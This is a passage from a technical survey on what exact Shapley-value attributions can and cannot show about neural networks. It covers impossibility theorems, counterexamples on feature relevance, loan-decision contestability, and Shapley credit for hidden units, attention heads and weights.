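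Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models' reasoning, but some of the instability may come from how Möbius terms are calculated. A four-way term adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output typically shifts by 0.1, independently of the others, the term shifts by about 0.4. Kang and colleagues avoided Möbius terms because they amplify noise. This amplification would also help explain why interactions among many words were the least stable in Qin and colleagues' tests. Whatever the cause, anyone reporting an interaction in a language model should first recompute it under a few harmless rewordings of the prompt. If its sign changes, the explanation describes one particular prompt and not how the model handles the question.

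## Inferences that exact Shapley values do not support

Suppose a bank has chosen a value function, computed its Shapley values exactly and sent them to a rejected loan applicant. The applicant cannot tell from these values alone how to raise the score, whether a feature with a negative attribution causes people to default, which features are safe to ignore, or whether the bank made a mistake.

### The sign and the direction of change

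A network with two hidden units can compute $f(x)=|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If the background data are −3 and 3, the output is 3 for both. For the input −1 the output is 1, so the network's only feature has an attribution of 1 − 3 = −2.

Moving a feature with a negative attribution to its average does not necessarily raise the output. At the input −1, $x$ has an attribution of −2 and is below its average of 0, but raising it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A negative attribution also does not imply that the output falls as the feature increases. This holds at −1, but at 1, where the attribution is also −2, increasing $x$ raises the output.

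The attribution compares the input only with the background. Replacing −3 or 3 with −1 lowers the output by 2. The attribution does not describe the output at 0, because 0 is neither the input nor a background value.

Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution can differ from the direction of the feature's effect. If $f(x)=2x$ and the background average is 5, the attribution is −4 for the input 3 and +4 for the input 7, yet increasing $x$ raises the output in both cases. Because the model is linear, one can recover the direction by dividing each attribution by the input minus the average, which gives the positive weight 2.

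No such correction works for neural networks in general. These three functions are all easy to build from ReLU units:

| Function | Output at −3 | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| $\lvert x+2\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| $1+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

Raising $x$ from −1 to 0 lowers the first output, raises the second and leaves the third unchanged. Someone who knows the input, the background, the output and the exact attribution still cannot tell which of these will happen.

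### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same problem can arise at any input once the networks are moderately flexible. The results apply to attribution methods that satisfy *completeness*, which is the efficiency axiom, and *linearity*. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

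Marginal and fixed-baseline Shapley values meet both conditions. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, also meets them. Conditional Shapley values can violate linearity because they may give credit to features the network doesn't use, but the theorems apply to them when the features are independent.

Two more assumptions concern the setting. First, the feature's possible values must extend beyond the small interval the user asks about, and some of the background data must lie outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow any chosen pattern inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of modest size can represent such functions.

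Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. The proof keeps the function fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until its background average gives the desired attribution. For example, $|x+2|$ increases at −1, but its background average gives it an attribution of −2 there.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user must decide from the attributions whether raising income would raise or lower the score. Call the rule's worst-case probability of being right its specificity when the first answer is true and its sensitivity when the second is true. For every possible rule,

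$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than ignoring them. The same is true for deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a bank's network might be far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over a simple family of functions, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n=2$, an input of 1 and background values of −0.9 and 0.9, the slope at the input is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The attribution is $0.19a-1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 5.3. The signs therefore disagree for 31% of the functions. Bilodeau and colleagues report rates between 25% and 50% for a range of similar backgrounds.

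Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and took 20 test inputs from each dataset. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output responded strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and the plain gradient (the network's slope at the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

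The experiments probably overstate the problem for the question about direction. In their test, a higher attribution counted as evidence that increasing the feature would help. This rule fails even for $f(x)=2x$ unless one also considers whether the input is above or below average. That failure could explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No input is below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the attribution then matches the sign of the weight. The SHAP values were also estimates, based on 500 sampled coalitions for the tabular data. Neither weakness applies to the theorem, which assumes exact values and covers every rule, including rules that use the input and the background.

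The result does not cover every question. In a linear model, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average gives the weight. For a tiny change to one feature, the gradient gives the effect on the output. For larger changes, the user can run the network on the changed input. One run at $x=0$ is enough to distinguish the three functions in the table.

Harder questions require more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can change the output by more than 1%. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach works best for specific questions about a few features.

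### Causes in the network and causes in the world

Marginal attributions describe the causal effects of a network's inputs on its output, as Janzing and colleagues argued, but they do not measure effects on the outcome the network predicts. Suppose a network forecasts rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas. A positive attribution to that number is correct, and increasing it in the input would raise the forecast, but handing out umbrellas would not make it rain.

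Sarpong and Commey describe most attributions as measures of association relative to a chosen reference distribution. These attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing association with causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

A feature can receive a large attribution without being associated with the outcome. In Martin and Haufe's simulation, breakfast was unrelated to diabetes, but a good predictor needed it to interpret the glucose reading. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that attributions from SHAP and several related methods depend on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is about the task.

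Its example is a well-known case from 2019, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in an image classified as a horse. The researchers established separately that the watermark was associated with one of the classes. People came to treat the two findings together as an example of attributions revealing what a model has learned, although the attribution alone would not have shown that the watermark was informative.

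Another reason for caution is that models with the same predictions can have different attributions. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, a model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ agree on every real case, but their marginal attributions credit different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that attributions for models with identical predictions credited different features in more than a third of cases, and that attributions for tree-based models differed systematically from those for linear models. The result held across all the datasets and several random seeds, and for both SHAP and LIME.

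Both sets of attributions can be exact, since each describes its own model, but they cannot both be the causal effects in the world. The systematic difference was between trees and linear models, so two neural networks might disagree less often. Training a few accurate models of different types is still a useful check, because a feature's credit is poor evidence about the world if it depends on the type of model. Agreement between the models proves little, though, since every accurate model might predict rain from umbrellas, which do not cause it.

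### Zero attributions and irrelevant features

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer-trial eligibility that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That inference fails when a feature's contributions cancel, as they did in the admissions example. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a simpler case. A classifier outputs $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. All three features are 0 or 1, and the value function averages the output over all combinations of the absent features' values.

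For the input (1,1,1), the output is 1. If only $x_2$ is present, adding $x_1$ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If only $x_3$ is present, adding $x_1$ lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. Otherwise adding $x_1$ changes nothing. The two changes have equal weight, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0, even though $x_1$ determines which of the other features the classifier uses.

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Here $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are the minimal sufficient sets, so $x_1$ is relevant even though its Shapley value is zero.

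The opposite error can also occur. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier with four features that outputs 1 only when $x_4=1$ and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.

| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Output when $x_4=1$ |
|---|---|
| 0,0,0 | 0 |
| 0,0,1 | 0 |
| 0,1,0 | 0 |
| 0,1,1 | 1 |
| 1,0,0 | 0 |
| 1,0,1 | 1 |
| 1,1,0 | 1 |
| 1,1,1 | 0 |

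For the input (1,1,1,1), the output is 0. Changing any one of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would turn it into 1, but fixing all three guarantees 0 whatever the value of $x_4$. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{1,2,3\}$, and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

To find the Shapley value of $x_4$, we need the average output with and without it:

| Number of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ present | Average output, $x_4$ absent | Average output, $x_4$ present | $x_4$ adds |
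|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so $x_4$ gets 11/64, or about 0.17. All four attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each of the other three. The irrelevant feature, $x_4$, therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up, but not that they are common. For irrelevant features with nonzero Shapley values, their lower bound is about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no features, and a much smaller share of those with five. They describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true share could be far higher.

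One could also object that these examples treat the class labels 0 and 1 as quantities to average. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer this with models that output ordinary numbers. One version of their smallest example is a network with two hidden units:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1)$$

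The network's outputs for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are −5, 3, 1 and 1. For the input (1,1), fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But the average output is 0 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only $x_1$ fixed, 2 with only $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed, so the Shapley value is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Multiplying the weights 8 and 6 by the same factor can make the Shapley value of $x_2$ arbitrarily large.

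Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to features that can take any value in a range. They also construct examples whose output is Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a limit on how steeply it can change. Researchers use this property to make networks robust. Other examples they construct can be differentiated any number of times. The problem can therefore occur even when a model's output is numerical and changes smoothly.

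### Two replies to the counterexamples

Logical relevance is a different property from the one Shapley values measure. In the four-feature classifier, learning that $x_4=1$ doubles the average output as long as at least one of the other features is unknown, and the positive attribution correctly reflects this. Feature $x_4$ is irrelevant only to guaranteeing the final decision. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that earlier work stated that features with "no influence on the prediction" would have a contribution of zero, and that readers will expect this. Their examples refute that expectation but do not show an error in the Shapley formula or its axioms.

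One can also change the value function so that $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example this is the unanimity game for $\{1,2,3\}$, so those features get 1/3 each and $x_4$ gets 0. In the three-feature example, fixing either $\{1,2\}$ or $\{2,3\}$ is enough, as in Shapley's glove market, so $x_2$ gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so contributions are never negative and cannot cancel out. A feature therefore gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

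A milder change is to define $v(S)$ as the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in $S$ are fixed. This repairs the example from Létoffé and colleagues, giving $x_1$ an attribution of 1/2 and $x_2$ an attribution of zero. It fails for the four-feature classifier, where the probability of an output of 0 is 1 minus the average output, so all the attributions change sign and $x_4$ still has the largest in magnitude.

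Huang and Marques-Silva object that any definition that respects relevance would be hard to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values are fast to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. This matters less for neural networks, whose ordinary Shapley values are already #P-hard to compute. More seriously, the guarantee-based version ignores any effect short of a guarantee. If a model has 20 features and its decision is certain only once all of them are fixed, each gets a value of 1/20, however much their effects differ.

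### Right and wrong decisions

A Shapley value depends on the network, the input and the background data, but not on the true outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical data, but one would repay and the other would default. Both are rejected with the same score and attributions, although the rejection is a mistake only for the applicant who would repay.

Some legal scholars have proposed combining explanations with common sense. For example, if an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, the model seems to have made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how much this argument can establish. They assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, and they call a decision "epistemically correct" if it follows from applying the bank's own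 risk threshold to the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features.

When an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, the conflict can establish that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's data, but not that this decision is wrong. The model might be wrong about slightly larger loans and right about the one requested. Theorems establish this for counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors (a method that finds rules under which the decision almost always stays the same). Counterfactuals and Anchors can reveal a wrong decision nearby, while LIME can reveal only an inaccurate probability nearby. Since most models make errors somewhere, neither finding is enough to overturn a decision.

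Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they consider a variant that uses counterfactual inputs. They think this variant cannot reliably detect even a nearby inaccuracy, because it relies heavily on predictions for inputs far from the applicant's. Ordinary Shapley values have the same weakness. For example, as $x$ increases near −1, $|x|$ falls and $|x+2|$ rises, but the attribution does not show this difference.

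Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other evidence for challenging a decision. The bank could retrain its model with different but equally defensible settings. If 30 of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 reject them, at least 30% of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct. This 30% is a minimum error rate for the bank's procedure on this applicant, not the probability that the rejection was wrong.

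An applicant could also show that the bank used incorrect data and that the model approves them once the data are corrected. This requires being able to run the model on other inputs. Attributions may help the applicant choose which entries to check first, although an entry with an attribution of zero may still need checking. Finally, a person contesting a decision may have evidence that was not part of the model's input. For example, a student accused of cheating because a detector flagged their essay can produce dated drafts.

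Once someone knows that a decision is wrong, attributions can help locate the cause. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) used a language model to classify companies by sector from their descriptions. The model gave the Voleon Group, a hedge fund, a 64% probability of being in technology and only 14% of being in finance. According to the Shapley values, "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology probability and took 0.20 from finance, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to finance and "trading strategies" 0.06. Chen and Guo concluded that the model was not sensitive enough to financial terms and might need further training on them. They recognised the error because they already knew what Voleon does, and the same attributions could have accompanied a correct answer for a technology company.

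### What exact values do support

The safest conclusion is that the Shapley rule assigns income 3 of the 8 points between this applicant's score and the reference score. This conclusion restates the definition of a Shapley value. A reader who accepts the axioms and the value function can consider the division fair.

Because a Shapley value is an average over coalitions, a feature with a Shapley value of 3 must raise the value function by at least 3 when added to some coalition. In network A, the feature adds 6 whenever $x_2$ is present. This inference holds for every network, but it does not identify the coalition, which may correspond to an unrealistic input.

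Chen and Guo prove further guarantees for fixed-baseline Shapley values. If replacing a feature's baseline value with its actual value never lowers the output, whatever values the other features take, that feature's attribution cannot be negative. If one feature raises the output at least as much as another in every context, its attribution is at least as large. Similar results let us compare the same feature across two models, but not different features across different models.

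One example uses FinBERT, a language model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94, against −0.04 for a neutral baseline sentence, and "strong" gets an attribution of 0.95. If "stable" replaces "strong", the score falls to 0.87 and the word's attribution to 0.57, while the attribution for "earnings" rises from 0.05 to 0.34. The attributions correctly rank "strong" above "stable" and also reflect that "stable" depends more on the word after it.

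These theorems derive a property of the attributions from known model behaviour, but users usually want to infer the behaviour from the attributions. Chen and Guo sometimes make this inference themselves. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" gets 0.12 and "earnings" gets 0.04, and they conclude that margins matter more for Tesla because the company is expanding rapidly. But a larger attribution does not establish a larger effect in every context. Even if it did, the finding would be about FinBERT, not about Tesla or its investors. With three phrases, there are only eight sentences to score, so one can check the required conditions directly.

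*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects conditional Shapley values to statistical tests of importance. For a feature $j$ and a coalition $C$, the null hypothesis is that the network's output has the same distribution whether one fixes only the features in $C$ or also fixes $j$. The absent features are drawn from their conditional distribution. The test computes one output with $j$ fixed and $K$ outputs without it. If $k$ of those $K$ outputs are at least as high as the output with $j$ fixed, the p-value is $(1+k)/(K+1)$.

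Teneggi and colleagues then combine the tests for all coalitions into one. For a network whose output is between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected p-value of the combined test satisfies

$$p_j\le 2\Bigl(1-\frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\Bigr).$$

A small p-value is evidence that the feature affects the output for at least one coalition. But even with a very large $K$, the upper bound on the p-value falls to 0.05 only when the Shapley value reaches 0.975. If no attribution is negative, the attributions add up to at most 1, so at most one feature can reach 0.975. In one example, a patient's weight gets 0.35, age 0.30, height 0.20 and blood pressure 0.15. The bound for weight is 1.3, which is useless because no p-value exceeds 1.

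A small attribution does not show that a feature is unimportant. The formula gives only an upper bound on the p-value, so the p-value can be small even when the attribution is small. The tests detect features that raise the output, so a feature that lowers it requires a separate test on 1 minus the output. Someone who needs a statistical claim about a feature should run the tests for the coalitions of interest instead of relying on the bound. Even a significant result does not show that the network uses the feature, because the tests rely on conditional sampling, which can attribute importance to unused features.

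## Input features, hidden units and weights

The Shapley values discussed so far divide a network's output among its inputs. An engineer repairing the network, or an auditor studying how it reaches its decisions, may instead want to know how much each hidden unit or weight contributes. Input attributions cannot show this, even when they are exact.

### What input attributions leave open

Networks A, B and C all have the attributions 3, 3 and 2 for the input (1,1,1), but they compute their outputs differently. In network A, one hidden unit turns on when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. In network B, one hidden unit turns off when either of them is 1. Network C has a separate unit for each feature. A reader can't tell from the attributions which network produced them or how many hidden units it had.

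Networks with different weights can also be the same function. For example,

$$6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2-2)$$

for every input, because doubling the number inside a ReLU doubles its result. In general, one can multiply a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. One can also reorder the units in a layer, and 100 units have about $10^{158}$ possible orders.

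Even a complete list of a network's outputs would not determine its weights, and Shapley values contain much less information than such a list. DeepSHAP uses the weights in its calculation, but it too returns attributions for the inputs.

Attributions can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point to similar cases in AI, where feature attribution and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A useful control is to compute the attributions again for a copy of the network with random weights. If the same parts of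 the image stand out in both sets of attributions, the attributions reflect the image more than anything the network learned.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In the SHAP literature, a feature is part of the input, such as an applicant's age. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, a feature is usually a concept the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often look for such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each internal state of the first as a combination of a few items from a long list. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls these items "learned features" and contrasts them with neurons, the field's usual name for hidden units.

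*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates an entropy value for each of a language model's attention heads, which move information between words. A separate logistic regression uses these values to make predictions about the model's answers, and the SHAP values explain that regression. A head with a large SHAP value is useful for the regression's predictions, but removing it from the language model might not change the model's answers.

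### Credit for hidden units

Shapley values can divide an output among hidden units by treating the units as the players. An absent unit keeps a fixed reference value whatever the input, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers call this replacement *ablation*.

Network A's output is $6h_1+2h_2$, and both hidden units equal 1 for the input (1,1,1). With a reference value of 0, the first unit adds 6 and the second adds 2, whichever unit is added first, so their Shapley values are 6 and 2. The hidden units do not interact, because the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ takes place entirely inside the first unit. In any network whose output is a weighted sum of a single hidden layer, a unit's Shapley value is its output weight times the difference between its value and its reference. One ablation gives this number, so there is no need to average over coalitions.

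Network B's output is $6-6h_1+2h_2$, where $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ is 0 for the input (1,1,1). Ablating the first unit by setting it to 0 therefore changes nothing, and the unit gets no credit. Setting it to 1, its value for the baseline input (0,0,0), lowers the output from 8 to 2 and gives the unit a credit of 6. Setting it to 0.25, its average over all eight possible inputs, gives a credit of 1.5.

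| Value of an absent unit in network B | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the eight inputs | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Value at the baseline input | 6 | 2 | 8 |

All these credits are exact. With a reference of 0, the first unit seems useless because its effect on the output comes from being off. Someone who wants to explain the difference between this input and the baseline should use the last row, which accounts for all 8 points.

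The credit each hidden unit receives also depends on how the network divides up its calculation. The four networks below compute the same function, and in all of them $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get an attribution of 3 for the input (1,1). Absent units are set to 0.

| Network | Credit for each unit | Output lost by removing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 6 | 6 |
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2-2)$ | 6 | 6 |
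| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 3, 3 | 3 |
| $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1))$ | 3, 3 | 6 |

Rescaling a hidden unit does not change its Shapley value, but splitting it in two does. Two units in parallel get the same Shapley values as two units in sequence, although removing one unit causes a loss of 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second. Shapley values for hidden units therefore omit interactions in the same way as those for inputs.

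### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) computed Shapley values for the filters in large image classifiers. A filter applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, and all its outputs together count as one player. Ghorbani and Zou replaced an absent filter's output with its average over a set of validation images. This blocks the information passing through the filter, as zeros would, but preserves the average signal reaching the next layer.

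The value of a coalition of filters was the network's accuracy with all other filters ablated and no retraining. Because accuracy is an average over images and Shapley values are additive, a filter's Shapley value is the average of its values for the individual images. A filter that is essential for some images and harmful for others can therefore have a value of zero.

Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has 17,216 of these filters, so a single full ordering would require over 17,000 accuracy measurements. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one at a time and stopped once accuracy fell below a threshold, since removing more filters would barely change the accuracy of a network that no longer worked. They also used a *bandit* algorithm, which stops sampling a filter once its confidence interval places it clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network,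 the algorithm reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those of ordinary sampling.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were chosen by neuron conductance, an earlier gradient-based measure, it took twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance.

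The ranking clearly finds filters that the network needs, but this is different from finding where it stores its knowledge. The top 100 filters were more common in the early layers, which detect simple properties such as colour and texture, and every later layer depends on these early layers. Fixing several early filters at their averages may also give the later layers combinations of values that no real image produces. Marginal values have the same problem with unrealistic inputs.

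To find the filters critical to one class, Ghorbani and Zou used the network's accuracy on that class as the value and excluded filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 filters for carousels lowered accuracy on that class to 8%, compared with 40% for the top 20 by conductance, and did not reduce overall accuracy. One of the critical filters for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

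The most practical results come from repairing networks. A network that classified gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of black women. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Without retraining, this raised accuracy for black women to 81.9% and average accuracy on the set from 84.9% to 91.7%.

They also removed the 16 filters most responsible for the success of adversarial attacks, which use tiny changes to an image to make a network misclassify it. This reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack.

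*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) applies Shapley values to hidden units to test networks for faults. It divides a change in a network's loss, a measure of its error, among the units and labels a unit "excitable" if its share exceeds a threshold.

### Attention heads and layers

Language models are usually transformers, which alternate layers of attention heads with feedforward layers. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. They trained it further on a task in English and then looked for heads that reduced its accuracy in other languages. They removed a head by multiplying its output by zero, and defined the value of a coalition of heads as the model's accuracy on 512 examples minus its accuracy with no heads.

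For each language, one study removed the attention heads whose Shapley values were very likely to be negative. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, removing four to nine heads improved accuracy in all 15 languages, by 3.7 percentage points in Chinese but only 0.4 in Swahili. In three languages, the gain could have been due to chance. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative value for each of the other 14 languages.

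Held and Yang report their largest gain for labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, a relative increase of 24.7%. Removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on the Shapley values. No head qualified for removal in seven of the 13 languages tested.

They also departed from the Shapley formula by sampling only coalitions with at least half the heads present, because they wanted to know how heads behave in a nearly complete network. This sampling reduces the credit for any head that has a substitute. Suppose either of two heads can supply the same 6 points. Each has a Shapley value of 3, because the other head comes later in half of all orderings. But if at least half the heads must be present, the other head is absent only about a quarter of the time, and each head's average contribution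 falls to about 1.5.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same cut-off to study how models handle linguistic phenomena. It stops sampling a head once the sign of that head's value is reasonably certain, so the signs it reports are more reliable than the magnitudes.

Attention heads also produce *attention weights*, which determine how much information each word receives from every other word. People often use these weights as explanations, but *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that they cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. *Attention flows* are the amounts that could flow through the whole system if the attention weights were the capacities of pipes between layers. The paper proves that, within a layer, these flows are Shapley values. However, they divide up the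 flow rather than the model's output, so the efficiency axiom does not make them add up to that output.

Shapley values cannot distinguish between whole layers in a simple feedforward chain if an absent layer gives the output it would give for the baseline input. Every later layer then receives its baseline input, so the network gives its baseline output unless all the layers are present. This is a unanimity game, and in a ten-layer network each layer gets a tenth of the credit, whatever it computes. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, so information can bypass an absent layer and different layers can receive different credit.

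### Networks built from Shapley values

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) presents ShapNets, networks whose hidden layers consist of Shapley values. Their basic module takes a few features, usually two to four, evaluates every coalition of them, and outputs an attribution for each feature.

A shallow ShapNet adds up the attributions from many modules to produce its output. In Network A, which has this form, one module could take $x_1$ and $x_2$ and output 3 for each, while another takes $x_3$ and outputs 2. Because Shapley values are additive, these attributions are the exact Shapley values of the whole network, and computing them takes almost no extra computation. However, an interaction cannot involve more features than fit into one module.

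A deep ShapNet removes this restriction by using one layer's attributions as the next layer's input, with zeros as the baseline. Wang and colleagues prove that its final attributions satisfy local accuracy and missingness, but these two properties do not make them Shapley values. Suppose the first layer computes

$$12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3.$$

For the input (1,1,1), its attributions are $z=(6,6,1)$. If the second layer computes

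$$z_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_2+12z_3-12),$$

the output is 18, and the final attributions are 6, 6 and 6. In terms of the original features, however, the network outputs 18 when all three are 1, 6 when only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are, and 0 in every other case. The exact Shapley values are 7, 7 and 4. The second layer treats $z_2$ as if it belonged to $x_2$ alone, although it also depends on $x_1$.

Because the attributions are part of the network, designers can train the network to keep them sparse or smooth. But the method requires building a new network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

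### Weights as players

Weights are the same for every input, so they are attractive candidates for a general explanation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls them a network's "most natural global components". Computing a weight's Shapley value requires choosing a value to replace it when it is treated as absent. Setting it to zero cuts the connection. Restoring its value from before training would measure the effect of the change made by training. Using an average over several trained networks would make little sense, because units with the same role can occupy different positions in each network.

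Network A has 11 parameters: six weights into the hidden units, two hidden biases, two output weights and an output bias. Five of them are zero and get no credit. The table shows the Shapley values of the other six when absent parameters are set to zero.

| Parameter | Its value | Credit for (1,1,1) | Credit for (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from $x_1$ to the first unit | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Weight from $x_2$ to the first unit | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
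| Bias of the first unit | −1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Output weight of the first unit | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Weight from $x_3$ to the second unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output weight of the second unit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 2 |

The parameters stay fixed, but their Shapley values change with the input. These values are also a poor guide to what each parameter does. The bias makes the first unit require both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Without it, the unit would add the two features, and the output for (1,1,1) would be 14. A reader could not infer this role from the bias's Shapley value of −2.5.

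The number of players is a further obstacle in large networks. A language model with 67 million parameters is very small by current standards, but evaluating a single random ordering of its weights would take 67 million runs. At a millisecond per run, that is almost 19 hours for one noisy estimate of each weight's value.

Many weights are also redundant. Ghorbani and Zou cite earlier researchers who removed a large share of a network's connections without harming its performance. If any one of 1,000 connections could supply the same 6 points, removing just one would change nothing, and each would have a Shapley value of 0.006.

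A large weight may not have a function. Turner and colleagues studied *interference weights*, which are connections within a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. These weights arise when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them separate. Two parts of the model that are never active together can have a large weight between them, even though the weight does not have the role its size suggests. The researchers therefore scored each weight in a one-layer transformer by its effect on the model's outputs and by whether it helped or harmed the model's predictions.

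### Circuits and parameter decomposition

Much research on the inside of networks uses methods other than Shapley values. *Circuit analysis*, for example, looks for a small set of internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour, and traces how they influence each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to trace circuits of individual neurons. In its test of subject–verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are", for example), about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. A circuit includes the connections between neurons, which a list of Shapley values leaves out.

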